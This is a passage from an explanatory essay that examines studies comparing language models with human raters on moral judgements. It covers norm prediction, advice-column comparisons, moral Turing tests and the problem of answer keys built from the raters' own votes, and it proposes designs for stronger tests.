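This comes to about 0.66 for seven people, slightly better than GPT-4.5, and 0.84 for four people, slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4. The calculation is rough because it treats all scenarios as equally divisive. But it suggests that the average opinion of about seven participants, who would not have to predict anything, could match a model ranked above all 555.

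### Errors the models share

Strimling and colleagues found that the models' errors across all 555 scenarios had correlations between 0.29 and 0.60. When one model rated a behaviour as too appropriate, the others usually did too. Some of this comes from chance error in the human averages, since an average that is too low makes every model's rating look too high. By the figures above, that would produce a correlation of only about 0.1, so most of the overlap comes from errors the models share.

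It also explains why combining models helps so little. The six correlations average 0.49. If four models have errors of similar size, averaging their answers reduces the error to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+3\times 0.49}{4}} \approx 0.79$$

of its original size, a reduction of about a fifth. Averaging four people with independent errors would cut it in half.

All four models greatly underestimated how appropriate people find mumbling at the movies. The human average was 4.0, and the models' estimates were between 1.0 and 1.9. They also overestimated the appropriateness of kissing there. People rated reading in church 6.4, but GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both gave estimates below 3. The researchers suggest that the participants were thinking of hymns and scripture, while the models interpreted the phrase as reading a book during the service. GPT-5 overestimated that rating, so the models do not share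 every mistake.

### Advice from a newspaper ethicist

Advice is harder to score, because a dilemma has no average rating to compare an answer with. Researchers have instead asked readers which advice they prefer. In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) took 50 questions from ten advice columns and showed each of 404 participants one question with two replies, the columnist's and ChatGPT's. Participants found ChatGPT's advice more balanced, complete and empathetic, and they couldn't reliably tell which reply was ChatGPT's.

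Two later studies used "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions. Dillion and colleagues published theirs in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, 900 people recruited online rated GPT-4o's advice as "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct" than Appiah's. The magazine doesn't report how large the difference was.

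Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out two weaknesses in that comparison. The raters were laypeople, who might miss subtle flaws in moral reasoning, and some of the columns may have appeared before GPT-4o's training data ended, so the model could have been trained on Appiah's answers. Their own study tested GPT-4 on 20 columns published after the model's release and gave it one of Appiah's replies as an example of his style. The judges included business students, laypeople, and an expert panel of academics and clergy, and none knew who had written which advice.

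Some judges rated advice from 1 (not useful at all) to 7 (extremely useful). GPT-4's average rating was 0.11 points higher than Appiah's (95% confidence interval −0.26 to 0.48). The other judges read both pieces of advice and chose the more useful one. The intervals in the table are converted from the paper's regression results.

| Judges | Chose GPT-4's advice | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
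| Laypeople | 59.6% | 53% to 67% |
| Business students | 51.3% | 43% to 60% |
| Ethics experts | 55.5% | 34% to 75% |
| All | 57% | 50% to 64% |

Only the laypeople showed a clear preference. Just 11 experts made these choices, and their interval is consistent with a strong preference for either side. The study had too few experts to establish that experts find GPT-4's advice as good as Appiah's, although it is sometimes described as showing this.

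A second experiment, with 642 laypeople, examined how much the source of advice matters. Participants who were asked in advance whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or an AI system such as ChatGPT chose the AI for 27.4% of the dilemmas. Another group read both answers with their sources labelled and found GPT-4's more useful 46.8% of the time, about seven percentage points below the 53.7% recorded when the labels were hidden.

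GPT-4's 53.7% lead over Appiah is uncertain because preferences varied considerably across only 20 dilemmas. Allowing for that variation, a rough 95% interval for the share preferring GPT-4 runs from 46% to 62%, which includes an even split. Meincke and colleagues also changed the question between groups, from whose advice people would want to which advice was more useful, so the rise from 27.4% to 46.8% may partly reflect the new wording. A programming error prevented the planned attention checks from running.

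Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objects to measuring moral expertise this way. He told Scientific American that a hurried online rater may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah thought about at length, and that it is wrongheaded to treat the average judgment of such raters as more reliable than Appiah's. The objection is strongest against words like "correct", because a layperson can say with some authority whether advice seems useful but would need to work through the dilemma to know whether it is right.

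Developers also train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, so a high rating from lay readers is close to what the training is designed to produce. Appiah is one person writing for a magazine audience, so the result doesn't show how other ethicists would compare.

### A moral Turing test

In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if people can't tell its answers from a person's. A machine could fail a moral version of this test by giving better answers than people do. The philosopher Colin Allen and colleagues therefore proposed a comparative version, which a machine passes if judges consider its answers at least as moral as the human ones. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran both versions in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*.

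The researchers asked 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course to write short explanations of why ten acts, such as robbing someone at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, were or were not wrong. For each act, they picked one of the best answers to compare with GPT-4's first reply to the same question. This selection favoured the students, though they were still beginners in philosophy.

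The 286 American adults in the final sample read each pair without knowing that a machine was involved. For every pair they answered ten questions, such as which response they agreed with more and which writer seemed more virtuous, and could say they had no preference. A participant's score on each question is the number of pairs on which they preferred one side minus the number on which they preferred the other, and ranges from −10 to 10.

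GPT-4 led by an average of 3.0 pairs out of ten on intelligence, 2.4 on rationality, 2.1 on agreement and 1.5 on trustworthiness. It led by just over one pair on virtue, fairness and being a better person, and the differences on compassion, emotion and bias were not significant. For overall quality, its median lead was a modest 1.4 pairs out of ten. The paper reports a large effect size ($r = 0.64$), which reflects how consistently participants favoured GPT-4 rather than the size of its lead.

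Afterwards, the researchers told participants that a computer had written one response in each pair and asked them to identify it. Participants were right about 71% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance, and their accuracy ranged from 58% to 82% across the ten pairs. GPT-4 had passed the comparative test, so it failed only the original one. Before being told, only seven participants had suggested that a machine might have written any of the answers.

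Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized GPT-4's answers because they seemed higher in quality, but there were simpler clues. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students' answers, and 70% of participants mentioned length or word choice as a difference, naming each equally often. The researchers accept that style and content are hard to separate. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply, attributes the models' apparent moral superiority to style. The original experiment can't rule this out, because it never presented the same reasoning in different styles.

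Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, found similar detection rates with two much older models from the GPT-3.5 family. Participants earned a bonus for each correct guess and identified the source 64% of the time for the older model and 71% for the newer one. In dilemmas that involve harming someone directly, such as pushing a person off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, participants agreed more with the newer model's answers than with those of 30 people. Yet across both models, they agreed less with answers they believed came from a machine, whether or not one had written them. Readers' agreement with moral text depends partly on who they think wrote it, as it did with "The Ethicist".

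### Moral reasoning with the clues removed

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models and found that most tests focus on whether models match human judgments in carefully prepared scenarios. In *Discerning What Matters* (2026), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues compare this to testing a system's mathematics by how well it predicts people's answers. The system would score well by repeating common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller.

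Kilov and colleagues instead had 590 people compare written analyses of moral cases. The judges chose which of two answers was better at identifying the morally relevant features, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching a conclusion and noticing what further information would help. The study compared six models' answers with the best available human answer to each of 12 published cases, chosen from answers by 22 laypeople.

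The researchers gave each model a strength $\beta$ relative to the human answers, which can be converted into the probability that a judge prefers the model:

$$\Pr(\text{model preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta}}$$

GPT-4o had the largest lead on identifying relevant features, with $\beta = 0.33$, so judges would prefer its answer about 58% of the time. It significantly outperformed the human answers on four of the five questions, and no model did significantly worse than people on any of them. These results again measure perceived quality, but separate questions make it clearer than a general rating of wisdom or usefulness what the judges were assessing.

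Published cases usually leave out irrelevant detail, and the models may have seen them in training. For a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new scenarios that hid the morally relevant facts among irrelevant ones, and added professional philosophers to the comparison. On these scenarios, several models did significantly worse than people at identifying which facts mattered. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are well behind the best systems of late 2026, so the result may not hold for current models. It does show that the earlier lead depended on using cases whose writers had already decided which facts were worth mentioning.

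## What the earlier disputes imply for claims about moral raters

The faults behind the disputed claims on ImageNet, GLUE and SuperGLUE recur in the five studies of moral raters in the table, though no single study has all of them. Bulla and colleagues ranked models against people who label moral language, as did Skorski and Landowska. Strimling and colleagues had models predict how appropriate Americans find everyday behaviour. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the *New York Times* ethicist Kwame Anthony Appiah, and Meincke and colleagues did the same with GPT-4.

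The first row counts only the people whose answers or advice competed with the model's. The advice studies have no reference labels, so their entries in that row concern the readers' preferences instead.

| Fault | Bulla and colleagues | Skorski and Landowska | Strimling and colleagues | Dillion and colleagues | Meincke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people | Present (six) | Present on Reddit (six), absent elsewhere | Absent (555) | Present (one) | Present (one) |
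| Little practice | Absent | Absent on Reddit and Twitter, unreported for news | Unreported | Absent | Absent |
| One expert | Absent | Present, as a check on disputed posts | Absent | Present | Present |
| Different items | Absent | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Doubtful reference labels | Present | Present | Absent | Present | Present |
| A metric that decides the order | Present | Present | Unreported | Absent | Present |

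The moral studies gave their human raters more practice than GLUE did. GLUE's crowdworkers practiced on 20 examples per task, while the Reddit annotators trained for two months, so lack of preparation is a poor explanation for the Reddit annotators' low scores.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, readers rated GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas above that of the columnist Kwame Anthony Appiah on every measure except nuance, where there was no significant difference. Scientific American quotes the researchers' conclusion that language models "have in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". A lead over one columnist is too narrow a basis for that conclusion, and the same problem arose on ImageNet when one person's error rate, Andrej Karpathy's 5.1%, was used as the human baseline.

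Scoring models and people on different items matters less than it seems to. Each participant in Strimling and colleagues' study rated 50 of the 555 scenarios, but the researchers also scored the models on each person's own 50 and got nearly the same ranks. Skorski and Landowska report no such check. The models they tested labelled every news passage, while the average crowdworker labelled about 112 of nearly 55,000. If one passage in ten expressed a given moral foundation, the share of those passages that the worker identified would be based on only about 11 passages. Such small samples make the ranks noisier but don't clearly favour the models or the crowdworkers.

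The choice of metric can reverse the result. Bulla and colleagues report that annotators had a higher overall F1 score than GPT-4 at judging whether a comment had any moral content, 0.84 to 0.81, but GPT-4 had higher accuracy, 94% to 88%. The annotators' lead on F1 depends on one annotator, who almost never reported moral content. GPT-4's F1 score was only 0.20 on that annotator's comments. On the other five annotators' comments, GPT-4 averaged 0.91 and the annotators 0.82.

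Strimling and colleagues give no correlations for individual participants, so the effect of the metric on the human ranking is unknown. The metric does change the order of two models, since GPT-5 had the highest correlation with the average ratings but a larger average error than GPT-4.5. People might rank higher on correlation, because someone who puts the scenarios in roughly the right order but overuses the ends of the scale has a high correlation despite a large average error.

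Doubtful reference labels are the hardest problem to fix. Strimling and colleagues avoid it because they asked the models to predict average opinion, which an average of about 40 ratings estimates reasonably well. The problem returns if someone treats that average as the correct moral answer.

### Where the comparison with photographs ends

When the Berkeley labelers disagreed about a dog's breed, they could consult a dog-show judge. Later researchers corrected the labels and rescored both people and models. These steps were possible because the dog's breed didn't depend on what the labelers thought.

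An ethicist who reviews a disputed moral item usually just adds another opinion. Some text benchmarks had the same difficulty. For example, nobody could state the rule behind the Quora labels. Moral foundation labels are a partial exception, because the theory defines each foundation, so an expert can at least catch clear misreadings. But for most moral items, the only available answer key is the raters' own answers.

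Suppose five raters and a model each judge whether each of four comments expresses loyalty. If the answer key is the raters' majority vote, the panel scores 100% by construction.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Score on the majority key | Score with own vote left out | Model's score on that second key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 75% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
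| Rater B | Yes | No | No | No | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| Rater C | No | No | Yes | No | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| Rater D | Yes | Yes | No | No | 50% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Rater E | No | Yes | Yes | No | 50% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| **Majority** | Yes | No | Yes | No | 100% | – | – |
| **Model** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 75% | – | – |

When the majority answer is used as the key, the model scores higher than D and E and ties with A, B and C. A perfect score would have put it ahead of all five raters, but only level with the panel's majority vote. On item 2 the model agreed with D and E, and it would lose the point even if those two were right and the others had overlooked something. An abolitionist would do badly on a test marked this way in a society where most people approved of slavery.

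Other ways of combining answers have the same limit. If the key is the panel's mean rating, that mean has an error of zero. The Dawid-Skene method that Skorski and Landowska used combines the answers of the people and the model to make the key, so no participant can do better than that combination.

The last two columns show the scores when each rater's own vote is left out of the key. The other four raters can tie, and here a tied item earns half a point for the rater or model being scored. Rater A falls from 75% to 37.5%, because A had voted with the majority on three items decided by three votes to two. The model now leads every rater by 25 points, although no answers have changed. Counting a rater's own vote therefore gives that rater an advantage that the model doesn't have.

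For mean ratings, the advantage depends on the size of the panel. If $x_i$ is one person's rating, $\bar x$ the mean of all $n$ ratings and $\bar x_{-i}$ the mean of everyone else's, then

$$x_i-\bar x=\frac{n-1}{n}\,(x_i-\bar x_{-i})$$

Including a person's own rating in the average they are compared with makes their error look 20% smaller with five raters and 2.5% smaller with 40. Strimling and colleagues don't mention excluding each person's own rating, but with panels of that size, including it could hardly affect their ranking, and any effect would favour the people.

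Bulla and colleagues did leave out the annotator they were scoring, but they counted a label as present if at least half of the others chose it. They required at least three annotators per comment. If that number includes the one being scored, some comments had only two others, and a single yes was enough to set the label. This would favour anyone who says yes often, as GPT-4 tended to do.

### What disagreement between raters means

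How much these limits matter depends on why raters disagree. Strimling and colleagues treat the ratings as estimates of a shared norm, citing psychological research suggesting that people try to infer others' attitudes when they make social judgments. On this view, disagreement is mostly error, averaging removes much of it, and the model closest to the average estimates the norm most accurately. Skorski and Landowska make a similar assumption when they estimate one true label for each text. Averaging removes error in this way only if the raters are all estimating the same thing and don't make the same mistakes.

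Other researchers think that much of the disagreement reflects real differences in values, so no single answer key exists. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist. For each possible response to a case, the ethicist rated how strongly four duties applied, such as respect for a patient's autonomy, and chose the right response. The program then found a rule that explained those choices. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it approximated the one who had trained it. Medical ethicists disagree about principles and ethical frameworks as well as particular cases, and averaging their answers might produce a position that none of them holds.

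Declerck and colleagues want benchmark builders to score systems against different groups of annotators, and to decide in advance what kind of labels they need. In prescriptive labelling, all annotators apply one belief set out in the guidelines, so departing from the guidelines is a mistake. Descriptive labelling records what different people believe. The Twitter and Reddit moral labels are closer to descriptive, but later studies scored them as if they were prescriptive.

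Asking the same raters again would help show whether they disagree mostly out of carelessness or because their values differ. Careless raters should often contradict their own earlier answers, while raters with different values should repeat theirs and keep disagreeing with each other. Both causes probably contribute. The Twitter annotators' habits were regular enough for a program to learn, but a regular habit can still be wrong, since an annotator can misread the guidelines the same way every time.

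Some answers may also be better than others even when raters disagree. A model that scores high on the panel's key may still not be competent. Kilov and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which language models reached "superhuman" scores on ethics datasets but still made basic moral errors.

A third position, leaving these questions aside, is that a researcher with 100,000 posts to label has good reason to use a model if its labels are closer to a panel's than those of the student who would otherwise do the work. This is reasonable, and the evidence for it is fairly strong for some moral foundations. But the model should be compared with the process it would replace. Many projects use three or more annotators per text, so the human standard there is their combined answer, not the average student's.

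Human annotators' errors can also partly cancel in a large dataset, as when one student sees loyalty everywhere and another almost nowhere. A single model that labels every text makes the same kind of mistake throughout, so adding more texts won't reduce the error. Anyone using a model should therefore check it against a human panel on a sample of the texts at hand, even if it ranked above most annotators elsewhere.

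### The same verdict for different reasons

If models and people reach the same verdict for the same reasons, agreement on a test is better evidence that they will agree on new cases. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (August 2026), by Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and their colleagues, tested whether models and people do this, using 100 items from each of five areas of ETHICS, an existing set of moral questions. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each item, as did seven models. In three of the areas (everyday wrongdoing, excuses for not doing a duty, and claims about what someone deserves), the annotators and models also chose their reasons from fixed lists.

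The three leading models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the annotators' majority on 88.3% to 88.9% of items. Any two annotators agreed with each other on 88.1%. These figures also illustrate the effect of a rater's own vote. With three raters and two possible answers, an item is either unanimous or split two to one, and only one of the three pairs agrees on a split item. If $s$ is the share of split items,

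$$1-\tfrac{2}{3}s=0.881 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s\approx 0.18$$

The three annotators split on 18% of items, and one of them is outvoted each time, so the average annotator matches the majority on about $1-0.18/3=94\%$ of items. That is five points above the best model, but the majority includes the annotator's own vote. Annotators agree with each other no more often than the models agree with the majority, so the five-point lead is weak evidence about who judges better.

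The models matched people less well on reasons than on verdicts. Where annotators could choose several principles, the study measured overlap as the number of principles both sides chose divided by the number that either side chose. If one side marks harm and respect and the other marks only harm, the overlap is 0.5. For single-choice questions, the table gives the share of answers that agree.

| | People with each other | Leading models with each other | People with all models |
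|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday wrongdoing | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Principles, excuses | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Main reason for judging an excuse | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Main reason for judging what is deserved | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

Machidon and Centa Strahovnik emphasise the 0.235 overlap on excuses, the lowest figure between people and models. But the overlap between people was only 0.265, so most of that divergence is ordinary variation among people. The gaps of eight to ten points on the single-choice questions are better evidence that models reason differently from people, at least in what they write. These gaps may still overstate the difference for the best models, because the last column includes four weaker ones.

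In one item, someone who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth offers the excuse that they stole the car. All the annotators and all the models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it as morally wrong. Across all the excuses, annotators most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), and the leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%). The leading models' verdicts on excuses matched the majority 88% to 94% of the time, so different verdicts can't explain most of this difference.

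If the driver had borrowed the car instead of stealing it, the excuse would be just as irrelevant. But a model that had rejected the excuse because of the theft, rather than because it was irrelevant, might then accept it. This prediction still needs checking, because the study didn't test such variations and a model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer.

For excuses, people also chose promise-keeping much more often than the models did. It was the most common principle among people, at 26.9% of mentions. On everyday wrongdoing, the leading models mentioned respect more often than people did (25.7% against 18.4%). The annotators all had a broadly Central European background, so some of these differences might shrink or grow with annotators from other backgrounds.

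*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) offers similar evidence. It compared the values that people and models mentioned when they explained their judgments of real-life dilemmas. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of people's. Part of that difference may come from comparing many people with a few models, since a large group can mention a wide range of values even if each member relies on only a few.

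Such differences in reasons may not matter for labelling work, where only the verdict counts. They matter more for advice, because someone asking for advice also needs to know which considerations should change their mind.

### A test that could support a stronger claim

A better test would use two panels of people who had no part in earlier datasets, and items written after the models' training ended. The first panel's answers would set the key. The second panel would answer the same items as the model, whose score would be compared with those of individual panelists and of the panel's majority answer. Using new people and items would ensure that the model had not learned the answers in advance. Using a second panel would mean that the human majority no longer scored 100% automatically, because it could differ from the key.

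If the model beat the second panel, it would be better than a panel of that size at predicting what the wider group thinks. Researchers could vary the size of the second panel and report how many people it takes to match the model, which is more informative than a percentile among individuals. They could also swap the panels' roles to check that the result didn't depend on which one set the answer key.

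People and models would need the same instructions and practice examples. Both could give their own judgments in one part of the test and predict the average answer in another. The results would show whether a model's advantage lies in judging or in predicting.

The researchers should publish every individual answer with its reasons, so that others can exclude raters or check whether the model matches one group of people better than another. Declerck and colleagues expect that requiring reasons makes annotators pay more attention and helps identify ambiguous items.

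The number of items matters too. Suppose that the model and the second panel's majority differ in whether they match the key on 15% of items. With $n$ items, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.15}{n}}$$

This is 2.4 points with 1,000 items and 11 points with 50, the number of dilemmas in the GPT-4o study. The published interval should also account for the choice of raters, for instance by repeatedly resampling both raters and items from the data. It would then show whether the lead is likely to hold up with other people and other items from the same sources.

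None of this would show that the model's moral judgments are better than the panel's. For that, the test needs a criterion that doesn't come from the panel's first answers.

Consistency is the easiest to measure. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) measures it by transitivity, which means that anyone who puts honesty above loyalty, and loyalty above politeness, should also put honesty above politeness. Someone who chose at random between the values in each pair would break this rule a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, describes studies that found low moral consistency in models, and others in which scores on a test of moral reasoning fell when researchers changed the language or the prompt. People should take the same consistency test, because they contradict themselves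 too. A model that did better than they did would have shown that it applies its standards more consistently, but not that those standards are good.

A second check is whether the model and the panel get the facts behind a dilemma right. Whether to tell a relative about a genetic test result, for example, depends partly on how likely the disease is and whether treatment exists. A doctor can determine both, much as the dog judge identified the breeds. If the model made fewer factual errors than the panel, it would have an advantage on the part of the dilemma that has a right answer, but that would not establish how to weigh the facts.

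A model could outdo the panel that set the key if both were scored against the panel's later, more considered answers. Some weeks after the first round, the researchers could show that panel the best arguments on each side of the disputed items and ask for new answers. If the panel's original majority matched its later majority on 80 of 100 items, and the model's original answers matched that later majority on 88, the model would have predicted the panel's considered view better than the panel itself did.

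Persuasive writing could produce the same shift even if the reasons were no better. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* raises this risk about an earlier comparison. The researchers should therefore rewrite all the arguments in one plain style and hide who made them. They should also ask some raters again without showing them any arguments, to measure how many answers change anyway.
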